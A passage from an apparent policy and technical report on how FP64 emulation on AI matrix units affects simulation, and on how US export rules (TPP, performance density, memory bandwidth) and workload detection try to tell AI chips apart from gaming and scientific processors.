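| B200 | INT8: 4,500 | 16 | 281 | 40 | 7 times |
| B300 | FP8: 5,000 | 37 | 135 | 1.2 | About 110 times |
| Rubin | FP8: 17,500 | 37 | 473 | 33 | 14 times |

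The gains on the RTX 4090 and B300 are large mostly because those chips have so little native FP64. On AMD's MI430X, which has 288 TFLOPS of native FP64, emulation would probably be slower than the native hardware. If the chip's FP8 rate is half its FP4 rate, FP8 emulation could reach at most about 124 TFLOPS.

Real gains are smaller, because the program also has to convert the numbers and reconstruct the results. Ozaki and colleagues measured this on a GH200, whose GPU has the same peak rates as an H100. For matrices of 16,384 × 16,384, native FP64 reached 61 TFLOPS and emulation reached 57 to 80, depending on the number of moduli and how carefully the program estimated the largest result. For matrices of 2,048 × 2,048, emulation reached at most 17 TFLOPS, compared with 57 for native FP64, because the extra steps took up too much of the time.

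On an RTX 4090, emulation reached 7.4 to 9.8 TFLOPS with 8,192 × 8,192 matrices, compared with 0.62 for native FP64. In tests on random matrices whose entries varied little in size, 14 or 15 moduli were enough to match the accuracy of native FP64.

### Emulation in Nvidia's software

In October 2025, Nvidia added FP64 emulation to cuBLAS, its standard library for matrix arithmetic. This first release used Ozaki I on INT8 matrix units. Many scientific programs already call cuBLAS, so they can use emulation without being rewritten.

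NVIDIA's *Unlocking Tensor Core Performance with Floating Point Emulation in cuBLAS* gives results for Quantum Espresso, a program that calculates the properties of materials. On an RTX PRO 6000 workstation card, emulation made the whole program 1.5 times as fast. Cutting the precision to 39 bits made it nearly three times as fast, and the results still agreed to 12 significant digits.

A threefold speedup is possible only if matrix products took at least two-thirds of the original running time. They took so long partly because this card's native FP64 is slow, at about 2 TFLOPS. On an H100 they would take a smaller share, and emulation would help less.

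In November 2026 Nvidia added Ozaki II to cuBLAS, which now chooses between the two versions automatically. The update also cuts the work of multiplying matrices of complex numbers, which are common in quantum physics, from four real matrix products to two. ServerNews reports that on the RTX PRO 6000, emulated FP64 products ran 10 times as fast as native ones for the smallest matrices Nvidia tested and 23 times as fast for the largest.

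Nvidia advertises 200 TFLOPS of emulated FP64 for Rubin, which is six times the native rate but only 42% of the upper limit in the table. Matsuoka suspects that the overhead of converting the numbers explains much of the gap. A test with matrices of different sizes could confirm this.

Nearly all of these measurements come from Nvidia or the method's inventors. Agullo and colleagues, the group of 40 numerical specialists, offer more independent support, as only one of them is listed as working for Nvidia. They consider emulation most compelling for large dense matrix products and far less attractive for programs limited by memory.

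### Uneven data

The scaling step is the method's main weakness. All the numbers in a row share one scale, as in a block-scaled format, so the largest number determines how much precision is left for the others. If the program keeps 55 bits, a number a billion times smaller than the largest in its row keeps only about 25 of them.

This often does no harm, because a small number usually contributes little to the result. But suppose a row contains 1,000,000 and 1, and the column it multiplies contains 0.000001 and 1. Both products equal 1, so they contribute equally, but one factor in each has lost about 20 bits.

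Nvidia's library checks for this before it multiplies. Bayraktar (2025), in *Precision Redefined*, describes the rule, which uses binary exponents:

extra bits = largest exponent in the row + largest exponent in the column − largest exponent among their products

In the example, the exponents are about 20, 0 and 0, so the library needs 20 extra bits, or 73 instead of 53. Seven slices provide 55 bits and each further slice adds 8, so it would need ten slices instead of seven, and 55 matrix products instead of 28. If emulation would take too long, the library uses native FP64. When emulation was faster than native FP64 on Nvidia's GB200, the check added about 10% to the running time on average.

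Nvidia also tried a test that academic specialists had designed to expose emulation. The test multiplies some entries of one matrix by factors of up to 2⁵¹² and divides the matching entries of the other by the same factors. The emulated results became inaccurate with the check turned off, but with it on, the library stayed accurate by switching to native FP64 when the test became too hard.

This safeguard therefore depends on the native FP64 circuits that emulation is supposed to replace. A B300 that switches to them drops to about 1.2 TFLOPS, and most AI-only chips don't have them.

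Dataconomy reports a related objection from AMD's Nicholas Malaya, who said emulation works well for well-conditioned problems such as the Linpack benchmark but can fail in materials science and combustion. Poor conditioning alone does not explain this, because it also magnifies rounding errors in native FP64, and an emulated product with enough bits should be no less accurate than a native one. The objection is stronger when the user fixes the number of bits in advance or the software doesn't check the data. Nvidia has also tested emulation successfully on two materials science programs, Quantum Espresso and BerkeleyGW.

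### Special values and software errors

FP64 has special codes for infinity, negative zero and "not a number" (NaN), the result of an operation such as 0 ÷ 0. Scientists rely on these codes to notice when a calculation has failed. Whole numbers have no such codes, so a carelessly written emulation could turn an error into an ordinary-looking result.

Nvidia's library checks the input for infinities and NaNs and uses native FP64 if it finds any. Its FP32 emulation, which builds each product from nine BF16 products, instead replaces an infinity with very large finite numbers and repairs the affected results afterwards, according to Bayraktar and colleagues. An infinity may come out as a NaN, but the program still gets a warning.

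Agullo and colleagues still consider the treatment of special values an open question. They also note that emulated results do not match native ones bit for bit, which matters to laboratories that check new software by comparing its output with old runs.

Emulation also adds complex software that can contain ordinary bugs. Nvidia's *cuBLAS Patches* describes one, present since the October 2025 release, that could produce incorrect matrices for certain data layouts. Nvidia fixed it in a 2026 update to CUDA 13.4.

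TechBriefly (2026) reports that AMD is trying emulation on its own MI355X chip. Malaya said the approach would be compelling if a laboratory could run native and emulated versions of a program and get the same answer faster from the emulated one.

### Matsuoka's case for FP8

Matsuoka argues that emulation can do much more than speed up large dense matrix products. Under certain conditions, he says, FP8 matrix units could do most of the computation in any simulation that programmers can express as matrix products, including many that are now limited by memory.

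On the B300, for example, emulation would raise the arithmetic limit from 1.3 TFLOPS to as much as 135. The stencil from the previous section would then be limited only by memory and could run three times as fast, at 4 TFLOPS.

For emulation to work, the program must keep the converted numbers on the chip. In the FP8 version, each 8-byte FP64 number becomes 30 bytes of remainders, so writing them to HBM and reading them back would use up the bandwidth that emulation is meant to exploit. The chip must also convert numbers about as fast as they arrive, while the matrix units work on earlier ones. Finally, the data must stay within the range where the method is accurate, and native FP64 must be available for any that falls outside it.

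Conversion is the hardest condition to meet. The GPU's vector units have to calculate every remainder, work that Matsuoka left out of his original model until three Nvidia engineers pointed out the omission. He now estimates that current software needs about 16 instructions per modulus, or 192 per number with 12 moduli. At his assumed rate of 75 trillion instructions per second, a B300 could convert about 0.39 trillion numbers per second, while its memory can deliver a trillion per second.

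That is too slow for multiplying a matrix by a single column of numbers, which uses each matrix entry in only two operations. The B300 would reach 0.78 TFLOPS on this task with emulation, compared with 1.3 natively. Matsuoka therefore concedes that this kind of multiplication should stay on native FP64 circuits for now, whether the matrix is dense or sparse. A program that uses the same matrix repeatedly could convert it once, but this helps only if the converted matrix fits in fast memory close to the processor.

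He also concedes that emulation falls short on the three-dimensional Fourier transform. For a grid of 1,024 × 1,024 × 1,024 points, he estimates that a B300 using emulation would take 63 to 87 milliseconds, compared with 12.9 if memory bandwidth were the only limit. Emulation would still be 1.3 to 1.9 times as fast as the B300's native FP64, but an older H100 should be faster than both. It would take about 31 milliseconds, because it has enough native FP64 to be limited only by memory bandwidth.

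Most of these results are modelled. Matsuoka's estimate for large dense matrix products on Rubin is about 235 TFLOPS, half the upper limit, and it falls to about 148 if the vector units execute fewer instructions per second than he assumes. He leaves measurements to a later paper. The estimates have changed a lot, partly because Nvidia published an FP8 rate for Rubin 4.4 times as high as the one he had been using.

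Matsuoka also has some stake in the outcome, since two of the three inventors of Ozaki II work at the RIKEN centre he directs. But he has published corrections that weaken his case and named the measurements that could prove him wrong.

### AMD's reply

In June 2026, AMD's Joseph George responded to the argument for FP8 by saying that AMD would keep FP64 in the near term because science and simulation could not compromise on precision, according to TechNews' *AMD 重申 FP64 不退位，混合精準度成 HPC 未來核心策略* (2026). According to Kampman, AMD said at the SC26 conference in November that Ozaki schemes suit less than 10% of supercomputing workloads and triple memory use.

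The 10% figure is plausible if it refers to programs dominated by dense matrix multiplication. Studies by Domke and colleagues and by AMD's own researchers both found that few of the programs they examined rely heavily on it. The share is much higher at laboratories that mainly do quantum chemistry or materials science.

But these studies don't fully address Matsuoka's proposal to rewrite stencils and other calculations as matrix products. AMD's figure describes today's programs, and rewriting them would take a lot of engineering. Until someone measures the rewritten programs, AMD has the stronger evidence about most simulations, and Nvidia has good evidence about large dense products.

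Whether the claim about memory holds depends on the software. Ozaki II turns each 8-byte number into about 16 one-byte remainders. Storing all of them beside the original would take about 24 bytes, three times as much. But Ozaki and colleagues' program discards each modulus's remainders before moving on to the next, so it needs much less extra memory. A program can also save memory by converting large matrices in blocks.

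### Simulation on AI hardware

Emulation makes it harder to tell what a chip is for from its native FP64 rate. The B300 has weak native FP64, but a laboratory that mostly multiplies large dense matrices might still prefer it to an H100. As emulation improves, simulation will depend more on the same matrix units as AI.

With emulation, a limit on dense arithmetic in short formats also limits science. That arithmetic had looked like the best target for a restriction because AI needs it far more than simulation does. Each TFLOPS of emulated FP64 takes 37 TFLOPS of FP8, so a chip restricted to 1,000 TFLOPS of dense FP8 could reach at most 27 TFLOPS of emulated FP64. Matching the H100's native FP64 rate of 67 TFLOPS would take about 2,500 TFLOPS of FP8, more than the H100 has.

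Simulations limited by memory would lose less. The stencil that could run at 4 TFLOPS on a B300 would need at least 148 TFLOPS of FP8. In practice it would need more, because rewriting a stencil as a matrix product adds many multiplications by zero. Even so, a chip with fairly modest matrix units might be enough.

Restrictions on AI-only chips could also do more harm to science than they do now. Researchers have already used emulated FP64 for quantum chemistry on Google's TPUs. With reliable libraries for such chips, more laboratories could use them without rewriting their programs by hand, although they would still need a CPU or GPU for work that requires native FP64.

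On the other hand, emulation gives scientists alternatives if they can't buy restricted chips. An RTX 4090 gaming card can reach 9.8 TFLOPS in emulated FP64, about the native vector peak of an A100. *Ozaki Scheme II Is Fast on CPUs Too* (2026) describes a version for the matrix units in Intel and Arm CPUs. These alternatives would mainly help with large dense matrix products, and only if the restriction did not cover the matrix units in gaming cards and CPUs.

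What the large research centres buy will partly determine how much simulation comes to depend on AI arithmetic. The MI430X and possibly Rubin HPC would let them keep using native FP64. ServerNews reports that the Genesis Mission, a US government programme for AI in science, is expected to use some native FP64 but rely mainly on emulation.

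## Restricting by chip specification

A government can restrict AI chips by setting limits on the specifications in their datasheets. The United States has done this since October 2022, so its export rules are the best test so far of how well such limits distinguish AI chips from other processors. Officials have revised the limits several times, partly because Nvidia kept designing chips that stayed just within them.

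### The older measure for supercomputers

US export rules already had a measure of computing power meant for supercomputers, called adjusted peak performance (APP). The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that writes export rules, introduced it in *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). To find a computer's APP, an exporter multiplies each processor's peak FP64 rate in TFLOPS by a weight and adds up the results. The weight is 0.9 for vector processors like those in older supercomputers and 0.3 for all others, which probably include GPUs. Arithmetic on numbers shorter than 64 bits does not count.

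The table compares APP with total processing performance (TPP), the measure in the newer AI chip rules. It assumes that AMD's FP4 rate for the MI430X is dense.

| Chip | Native FP64 (TFLOPS) | APP, at a weight of 0.3 | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 67 | 20 | 15,824 |
| B300 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 60,000 |
| Rubin | 33 | 10 | 140,000 |
| MI430X | 288 | 86 | 36,800 |

The B300 has almost four times the H100's TPP but less than a fiftieth of its APP. Under the older APP rule, a computer can be exported to most countries without a licence if its APP is 70 or less. Leaving out the CPUs, a server with eight H100s would score about 160, while one with eight B300s would score less than 9 even at the higher weight. A limit on APP would therefore restrict computers used for simulation but miss one of the best AI chips.

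### Total processing performance

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defines the newer measure as

TPP = peak operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the operation

The bit length is that of the longer number in each multiplication. A multiply-and-add counts as two operations, as it does on most datasheets, and only rates for dense matrices count. If a chip supports several formats, the exporter calculates a score for each and uses the highest. A chip reaches the main threshold of 4,800 with 300 TFLOPS in FP16 or 600 trillion operations per second in 8-bit integers (INT8).

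Multiplying a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it processes gives comparable scores across formats if the speed doubles each time the bit length halves. The H100's speed roughly doubles from FP16 to FP8, so it scores about the same in both. Rubin's speed more than quadruples over the same step, so it scores 64,000 in FP16 but 140,000 in FP8 and FP4.

The next table applies the October 2023 thresholds to exports to China. The MI325X's rate comes from Tom's Hardware's *U.S. posts official H200 and MI325X AI GPU export rules to China*.

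| Chip | Dense rate, in trillions of operations per second | TPP | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | FP16: 989 | 15,824 | Full licence |
| AMD MI325X | FP16: 1,300 | 20,800 | Full licence |
| AMD MI430X | FP4: 9,200 | 36,800 | Full licence |
| H20 (made for China) | FP16: 148 | 2,368 | None |
| RTX 4090 | INT8: 661 | 5,288 | Expedited licence |
| RTX 4090D (made for China) | INT8: 588 | 4,704 | None |
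| RTX 5090 | FP4: 1,676 | 6,704 | Expedited licence |
| RTX 5090D (made for China) | FP4: 1,188 | 4,752 | None |

All three chips that Nvidia made for China score just below a threshold. The RTX 4090D scores about 2% below 4,800, and the RTX 5090D scores 1% below it. The H20 scores about 1% below 2,400, where a lighter set of requirements begins.

### Link speed in the first rule

The first AI chip rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), covered only chips that met two conditions. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, a chip had to have a TPP of at least 4,800 and at least 600 GB/s of bandwidth to other chips, counting both directions. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, with a TPP of 4,992 and 600 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth.

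Link speed separated AI chips from gaming cards well. The RTX 4090 exceeds the TPP threshold, but the 2022 rule did not cover it because its only link is a 64 GB/s PCIe connection. Link speed was less effective at exempting chips used for large simulations, because supercomputer GPUs often have fast links too.

However, Nvidia easily avoided the criterion by selling China the A800 and H800, which had the same matrix speeds as the A100 and H100 but only 400 GB/s of link bandwidth. How much the lower bandwidth slows a program depends on how much time the program spends exchanging data. The table uses the earlier training example, in which eight GPUs share one layer, and assumes that the GPUs run at their peak rates and cannot exchange data while they calculate.

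| GPU | Arithmetic | Exchanges | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5.3 ms | 1.6 ms | 6.8 ms |
| A800 | 5.3 ms | 2.4 ms | 7.6 ms |
| H100 | 1.7 ms | 1.0 ms | 2.7 ms |
| H800 | 1.7 ms | 2.4 ms | 4.0 ms |

The A800 takes 11% longer than the A100, and the H800 takes 48% longer than the H100. Developers can reduce the difference by overlapping the two steps. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite DeepSeek, which reportedly trained on a few thousand H800s and reorganised its software to make up for the slower links.

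Nvidia also cut the H800's FP64 rate to about 1 TFLOPS, probably because the 2022 rule separately restricted chips for large supercomputers. This left Chinese buyers with a chip that was nearly useless for FP64 simulation but still very good for AI, the opposite of what a rule aimed only at AI should achieve.

### Performance density

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the link criterion, explaining that chips outside the first rule could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability". In its place came performance density, which is TPP divided by chip area in square millimetres. The thresholds for data-centre chips are:

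| TPP | Performance density | Requirement for China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Full licence |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 5.92 or more | Full licence |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Expedited licence |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | 3.2 to 5.92 | Expedited licence |

According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, chip area includes all logic dies made with non-planar transistors (generally those from 16-nanometre processes or newer), along with their caches. It excludes separate memory stacks such as HBM.

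The density test is meant to stop buyers from replacing one large chip with several small ones. If Nvidia cut the H100's design into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of 3,956, below the main threshold. But the density would stay at 19.4, so each would still need a full licence. To avoid the requirement, Nvidia would have to cut the design into ten chips, each with a TPP of 1,582. Even then, the ten chips would have to go on separate circuit boards because, according to CSET, all the chips on one board count together.

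Makers can also lower a chip's density by leaving part of it unused. The H20 uses the same 814-square-millimetre die as the H100 but has about 85% less matrix speed. Its total processing performance is 2,368, which divided by 814 gives a density of 2.9, below the 3.2 threshold. If Nvidia had achieved the same performance on a 400-square-millimetre die, the density would have been 5.92 and the chip would have needed a full licence. A wasteful design can therefore pass the density test when an efficient one with the same speed would fail.

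### "Designed or marketed" for data centres

Chips that are not "designed or marketed" for data centres need no licence below a TPP of 4,800, whatever their density. Above that, the exporter can use the expedited process, notifying the government and waiting 25 days for a decision. The exemption is meant to exclude gaming cards and to keep the rule from covering more of them as they get faster.

Because of this test, two cards that use Nvidia's AD104 chip face different rules. The L4, a server card, has a TPP of about 1,940. Its density is 6.6, so it needs a full licence for China. The RTX 4070 Ti, a gaming card, has a higher TPP, about 2,570, but needs no licence.

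According to CSET, officials look at a chip's advertising and also its hardware, such as whether it has a special high-bandwidth socket. This makes the test harder to evade than its wording suggests. But the test is still a poor guide to whether a buyer could put the chip in a data centre, since gaming cards run AI models well.

So far the rule has affected only the fastest gaming card in each generation. The RTX 5090 has a TPP of 6,704, well above the 4,800 threshold. The next card down, the RTX 5080, has a TPP of about 3,600, so its successor would need a licence if its TPP were a third higher. The top card's TPP has nearly tripled since the RTX 3090, which had about 2,300, so a fixed threshold will probably affect more players over time.

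A limit on matrix speed need not make games much slower. For the RTX 4090D, Nvidia disabled 14 of the RTX 4090's 128 active multiprocessors, which also slowed games. For the original RTX 5090D, it kept all of the RTX 5090's vector lanes and cut only the matrix rate, by 29%. Most games should run about equally well on both cards, though neural rendering has less matrix capacity available on the 5090D.

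Even if their matrix units were removed, gaming cards would eventually reach the threshold, because TPP also counts ordinary vector arithmetic. The RTX 5090's 105 TFLOPS of vector FP32 would alone give it a TPP of 3,360. A future gaming card with 150 TFLOPS of vector FP32 would reach 4,800.

### A chip with only double precision

The TPP definition has no upper limit on bit length, so FP64 counts. A chip that had no matrix units and could calculate only in FP64 would reach a TPP of 4,800 at 75 TFLOPS. Its owner could run a neural network on it by converting the numbers to FP64, but the chip would have less than a quarter of the A100's FP16 speed.

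AMD's MI430X far exceeds this level. Its 288 TFLOPS of FP64 would give it a TPP of 18,432 even if AMD removed every short format, which is higher than the H100's actual TPP. Counting only FP64, the MI300X would score about 10,400, and the H100, with 67 TFLOPS, would score 4,288, just below the threshold.

The US government may want to restrict such chips anyway, since the Bureau of Industry and Security lists among its concerns weapons of mass destruction and the exascale supercomputers that can help design them. But for a government that wants to restrict only AI, including these chips is clear overreach.

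The simplest fix would be to leave FP64 out of TPP. The imagined chip would then score zero, while the MI430X would still score 36,800 because of its FP4 arithmetic. But the exemption should not cover every format longer than 16 bits, because a designer could then build a fast AI chip around TF32.

Under the 2023 thresholds, a company could already sell a useful simulation chip without a licence. A chip with Rubin's 33 TFLOPS of FP64, twice that rate in FP32 and no matrix units would have a TPP of 2,112, so it would need no licence as long as its die was larger than 660 square millimetres. The thresholds do not limit memory, so the chip could have Rubin's 22 TB/s of bandwidth and run stencils as fast as Rubin. It would be much worse at large dense matrix products, because it could not use emulated FP64.

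### CPUs with matrix units

The rules also apply to some CPUs, even though the bureau's list of example chips leaves them out. CSET analysed more than 900 AI chip products and found that three Tachyum Prodigy CPUs and Tesla's D1, which it classes as a CPU, might need a full licence for China. Thirteen Intel Xeon data-centre CPUs appeared to need an expedited one.

These CPUs reach the thresholds because designers have added matrix units to run AI models faster without a GPU. Intel's Xeon Platinum 8592+, for example, has 64 cores, and each can perform 2,048 INT8 operations per clock cycle. If all the cores run at 2.9 GHz, the chip performs 380 trillion operations per second and has a TPP of about 3,040. Its two dies cover about 1,526 square millimetres, so the density is 2.0 and the chip falls in the expedited tier.

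But the cores can reach 2.9 GHz together only under good conditions. At the guaranteed base speed of 1.9 GHz, the TPP would be about 1,990 and the chip would need no licence. CSET uses the higher speed where it is available because the rules require the theoretical maximum, but it notes that the government has not said which speed exporters should use for CPUs.

CSET expects designers could easily get around the problem by disabling the matrix units. On the Xeon, this would cut the TPP to about 380, because the vector units do only an eighth as many INT8 operations per cycle. Most simulations would lose little performance. Intel did something similar when it disabled a set of vector instructions on its Alder Lake CPUs, first in software and later by physically changing the chip. A physical change is much better for export control, because a buyer may be able to reverse a software limit.

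The government also needs a way to spot restricted designs before factories make them. Since 2023, manufacturers have had to investigate designs that combine HBM with more than 50 billion transistors. Most AI chips meet both criteria, while gaming chips do not because they have no HBM. The rule would often miss CPUs, which also rarely have HBM, and it would flag a large simulation GPU just as it would an AI chip.

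The Bureau of Industry and Security took a stricter approach in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which requires manufacturers to presume that certain advanced logic chips are restricted data-centre chips unless there is evidence to the contrary. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that a November 2026 rule left fewer ways to overcome that presumption when the chip's designer is not on an approved list. The presumption reduces leakage but puts the burden of proof on designers of ordinary processors.

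### Limits on memory

None of the 2023 thresholds measures memory, which usually limits text generation. The H20, for example, is poor for training large models but very good for running them. It has only 15% of the H100's matrix speed but about 4 TB/s of memory bandwidth, compared with 3.35 TB/s for the H100. With the 32-billion-weight model from the section on memory, the H20 could generate up to 222 tokens per second for one user, and the H100 up to 186.

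The first US limit on memory, in December 2024, applied to HBM sold separately. It covers stacks with more than 2 GB/s of bandwidth per square millimetre. One of Rubin's HBM4 stacks delivers 2,750 GB/s, so it would need an area of 1,375 square millimetres to stay within the limit, more than ten times that of a typical stack. Del Sozzo and colleagues say that HBM2 generally seems to remain exportable, while HBM2e and later versions are generally restricted.

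The control on HBM exempts memory already packaged with a processor, because the TPP and density limits apply to the finished chip instead. The control therefore mainly affects companies that make their own processors and need memory for them. It does not affect gaming cards, which use GDDR. But HBM works equally well with AI chips and simulation chips, so the control cannot restrict one without the other.

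In April 2025 Nvidia disclosed that the government now required a licence for the H20 and other chips that matched its memory bandwidth or link speed. Later that year Nvidia replaced the RTX 5090D with a version with a quarter less memory bandwidth, which suggests that such limits had begun to affect gaming cards too.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced a published limit on memory bandwidth in January 2026. Until then, the government presumed it would deny licences to export the most advanced chips to China. It now reviews applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. (DRAM is the type of memory in both HBM and GDDR.) The rule names two chips that qualify, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X.

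| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth | Eligible for case-by-case review |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 15,832 | 4.8 TB/s | Yes |
| MI325X | 20,800 | 6 TB/s | Yes |
| B300 | 60,000 | 8 TB/s | No |
| Rubin | 140,000 | 22 TB/s | No |
| MI430X | 36,800 | 23.3 TB/s | No |

The MI325X is only 1% below the TPP limit of 21,000, so the bureau probably chose that limit to include it. Exporters must also meet conditions such as showing that US customers have enough supply.

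An independent US laboratory must also test samples from each shipment for TPP, memory bandwidth, link bandwidth and the capacity of memory in the same package. This improves on the 2023 definition, which uses the highest speed the chip's maker advertises. Testing can reveal a chip that is faster than advertised, though it may not show whether a buyer could later remove a software limit.

The definition of memory bandwidth covers both HBM and GDDR, so a designer cannot avoid the limit by switching between them. It does not cover SRAM, where Nvidia's Groq LPU keeps all its data, so the LPU's DRAM bandwidth would count as zero and only the TPP limit would apply.

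The memory limit would also slow simulation. At 6,500 GB/s, the stencil from earlier sections could run at no more than 3.3 TFLOPS, compared with 11 on Rubin. A scientific chip that is fast enough in FP64 to need a licence and has current HBM4 will probably exceed the memory limit even if it has no matrix units.

### The gap between restricted and unrestricted chips

Del Sozzo and colleagues measured how much the rules limit the best Nvidia data-centre GPU that can be exported to China. The B300 had 23.6 times the TPP of the H20, the best chip Nvidia could export there under the rules of early 2025. After the US government agreed to allow exports of the H200, the ratio fell to 3.54. The original 2022 rule would have left the same ratio, because it allowed exports of the H800, which has the same matrix speeds as the H200.

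These ratios imply a TPP of about 56,000 for the B300, slightly lower than the 60,000 that follows from Nvidia's current FP4 rate. Rubin has since widened the gap, with a TPP almost nine times that of the H200.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the work. In FP16, which both chips support, the B300 is only about 2.5 times as fast as the H200. Its memory bandwidth is twice that of the H20 and 1.7 times that of the H200. A developer who trains large models in short formats would notice most of the gap in TPP, while one who generates text for a few users at a time would notice much less.

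### Comparing the possible tests

The table compares six tests, each of which a government could use alone. The rendering test would exempt any chip with rendering hardware, and the marketing test would restrict any fast chip sold for data centres.

| Test | Overreach on games | Overreach on simulation | Leakage | Redesign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix speed in short formats | Low, if the limit is above the best gaming card | Low for FP64-only chips, high for chips that also do AI | Gaming cards in large numbers; slow chips with fast memory | Hard, because the chip loses AI speed |
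| Ratio of FP8 to FP64 speed | High | Low | High: the H100 and MI430X pass | Possible, but FP64 circuits take up chip area |
| Memory bandwidth | Low | High | Chips that use SRAM; chips for processing prompts | Fairly hard for text generation, easier for other work |
| Link speed | None | High for Fourier transforms, low for stencils | High: the A800 and H800 pass | Easy: disable some links |
| Rendering hardware | None | High | Server cards with gaming chips | Easy: add a small renderer |
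| Marketing | Low | High | Gaming cards in data centres | Very easy, unless officials also check the hardware |

The ratio of FP8 to FP64 speed does not reliably separate AI chips from gaming cards, which also have almost no FP64. The ratio is about 4,200 on the B300, 30 on the H100 and 16 on the MI300X, but it is a little over 500 on both Rubin, an AI chip, and the RTX 5090, a gaming card. Like a test of FP64 speed alone, it would be useful only for chips already above a limit on matrix speed, where it could distinguish a B300 from an MI430X.

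Rendering hardware is just as weak a test. If the government exempted any chip with rendering hardware, a maker could qualify at little cost by including as little as the H100 has. The government could instead require a minimum ratio of rendering speed to matrix speed, but that would still exempt server cards with gaming chips, such as the L40S, and would restrict almost every GPU designed for simulation.

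Speed at low-precision matrix arithmetic seems to be the best single test, because a company cannot lower it without making the chip worse at AI. The best gaming card, the RTX 5090, has a total processing performance (TPP) of 6,704 and the H100 has 15,824, so a limit of 10,000 would currently separate them. But that limit would miss the A100, which has a lower TPP than the RTX 5090 even though it is usually better for training large models.

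The government could correct this by counting only operations that multiply in FP16 and add the results in FP32. The RTX 5090 would then score 3,360, the A100 4,992 and the H100 15,824, so a threshold of 4,000 would separate the gaming card from both data-centre GPUs. But this depends on Nvidia continuing to slow these operations on gaming cards. The RTX PRO 6000, which uses the same chip as the RTX 5090 without the slowdown, would score about 8,060. The test would also miss chips built mainly for FP4.

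Researchers on AI governance have not settled on a definition of AI chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) discusses the difficulty of defining them. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) treats it as an open question which specifications of chips and clusters matter for training advanced models. The specifications that matter change with developers' methods. If developers learn to train with less communication between chips, link speed becomes a less useful test. Memory bandwidth becomes more useful if they spend more computing power on generating text.

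The hardest chips to classify are those that are good at both AI and simulation. The MI430X could stay below a TPP of 4,800 with its FP64 circuits intact only if a government left FP64 out of the measure and AMD cut the chip's FP4 rate by 87%, to 1,200 TFLOPS. These changes would not affect a laboratory that uses only native FP64, but one that trains neural networks inside its simulations would lose most of the speed it bought the chip for.

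## Restricting by workload

A government could restrict the programs that run on a chip instead of the chip itself, which would let a laboratory buy MI430Xs while still limiting AI. Software or circuits would have to detect AI work and slow it down without slowing simulations or games. The only mass-market trial of this idea so far targeted cryptocurrency.

### Nvidia's mining limiter

In early 2021, miners of the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying gaming cards faster than Nvidia could supply them. Nvidia responded with a limiter called Lite Hash Rate, first in the RTX 3060 and then in newly made versions of other gaming cards. It was supposed to detect Ethereum mining and slow the card enough to make mining less profitable, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022).

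Ethereum mining was an unusually easy target because every miner had to run the same algorithm. For each guess at a solution, the algorithm made 64 reads of 128 bytes from scattered places in a table of several gigabytes. An RTX 3080 Ti making 103 million guesses per second therefore read about 840 GB per second, more than 90% of its memory bandwidth. Nvidia did not publish exactly what its limiter detected, but few games would sustain that pattern for hours.

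The limiter also slowed Ethereum Classic, whose algorithm is nearly identical, but other currencies ran at full speed. Miners eventually found ways to bypass most or all of it. Nvidia removed it in a driver update in October 2022, a month after Ethereum stopped relying on GPUs. In PC Gamer's test, the update raised an RTX 3080 Ti from 75 million to 103 million guesses per second on Ethereum Classic, so the limiter had reduced the card's speed by about 27%.

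AI is a much broader target. Neural networks come in many sizes, designs and number formats, so a limiter that recognised one program would miss most of the others. A limiter broad enough to catch them all would be more likely to restrict other workloads too.

Nvidia may have tried a workload limit on AI too. Tom's Hardware's *China-tailored RTX 5090D has AI and cryptomining limiters* describes a forum user's claim that the driver slows the card after three seconds of AI inference or mining, but apparently doesn't slow generative AI. This evidence is weak because it comes from one person, and running a generative model is also inference. HWCooling's *GeForce RTX 5090 gets Chinese D version, no performance reduction* had also predicted software limits on unchanged hardware.

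For the next version, the RTX 5090 D v2, Nvidia cut the memory from 32 to 24 GB and narrowed the memory connection. Those limits apply to every program, including games. In May 2026, Chinese customs refused to admit the card anyway, according to Jon Peddie Research's *Second best not good enough says China* (2026).

### Recognising AI from physical measurements

Two studies from 2026 suggest that broad kinds of work are fairly easy to recognise from outside the program. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 and recorded the current about ten million times a second, for five seconds at a time.

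They tested 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion weights. For each model they made ten recordings of inference and ten of each of three kinds of training, or 680 in all. They also made ten recordings of each of 25 non-AI workloads, including an idle GPU, bringing the total to 930.

Their classifier is software that sorts recordings into AI and other work, and then the AI work into training and inference. It was right 97% of the time on language models that were new to it. Labeling everything "training", the most common category, would have been right 55% of the time. The classifier ignores the absolute strength of the current, so it can't simply label every busy GPU as AI.

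In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that Nvidia GPUs already provide, such as power, temperature, memory in use and PCIe traffic, so they needed no probe. They took the readings once a second. Their dataset covers nine GPU models, from a laptop RTX 4050 to a B200.

| Kind of work | Runs |
|---|---|
| AI training | 867 |
| AI inference | 352 |
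| Scientific computing | 65 |
| Cryptocurrency mining | 36 |
| Rendering and video | 36 |
| Idle GPU | 34 |
| Other | 14 |

This classifier only had to detect whether a GPU was training a model. Given 30 seconds of readings, it was right 98.2% of the time. It missed 1.1% of the training and mistook 3.06% of the other work for training. Both studies also tested deliberately disguised training, and robustness varied.

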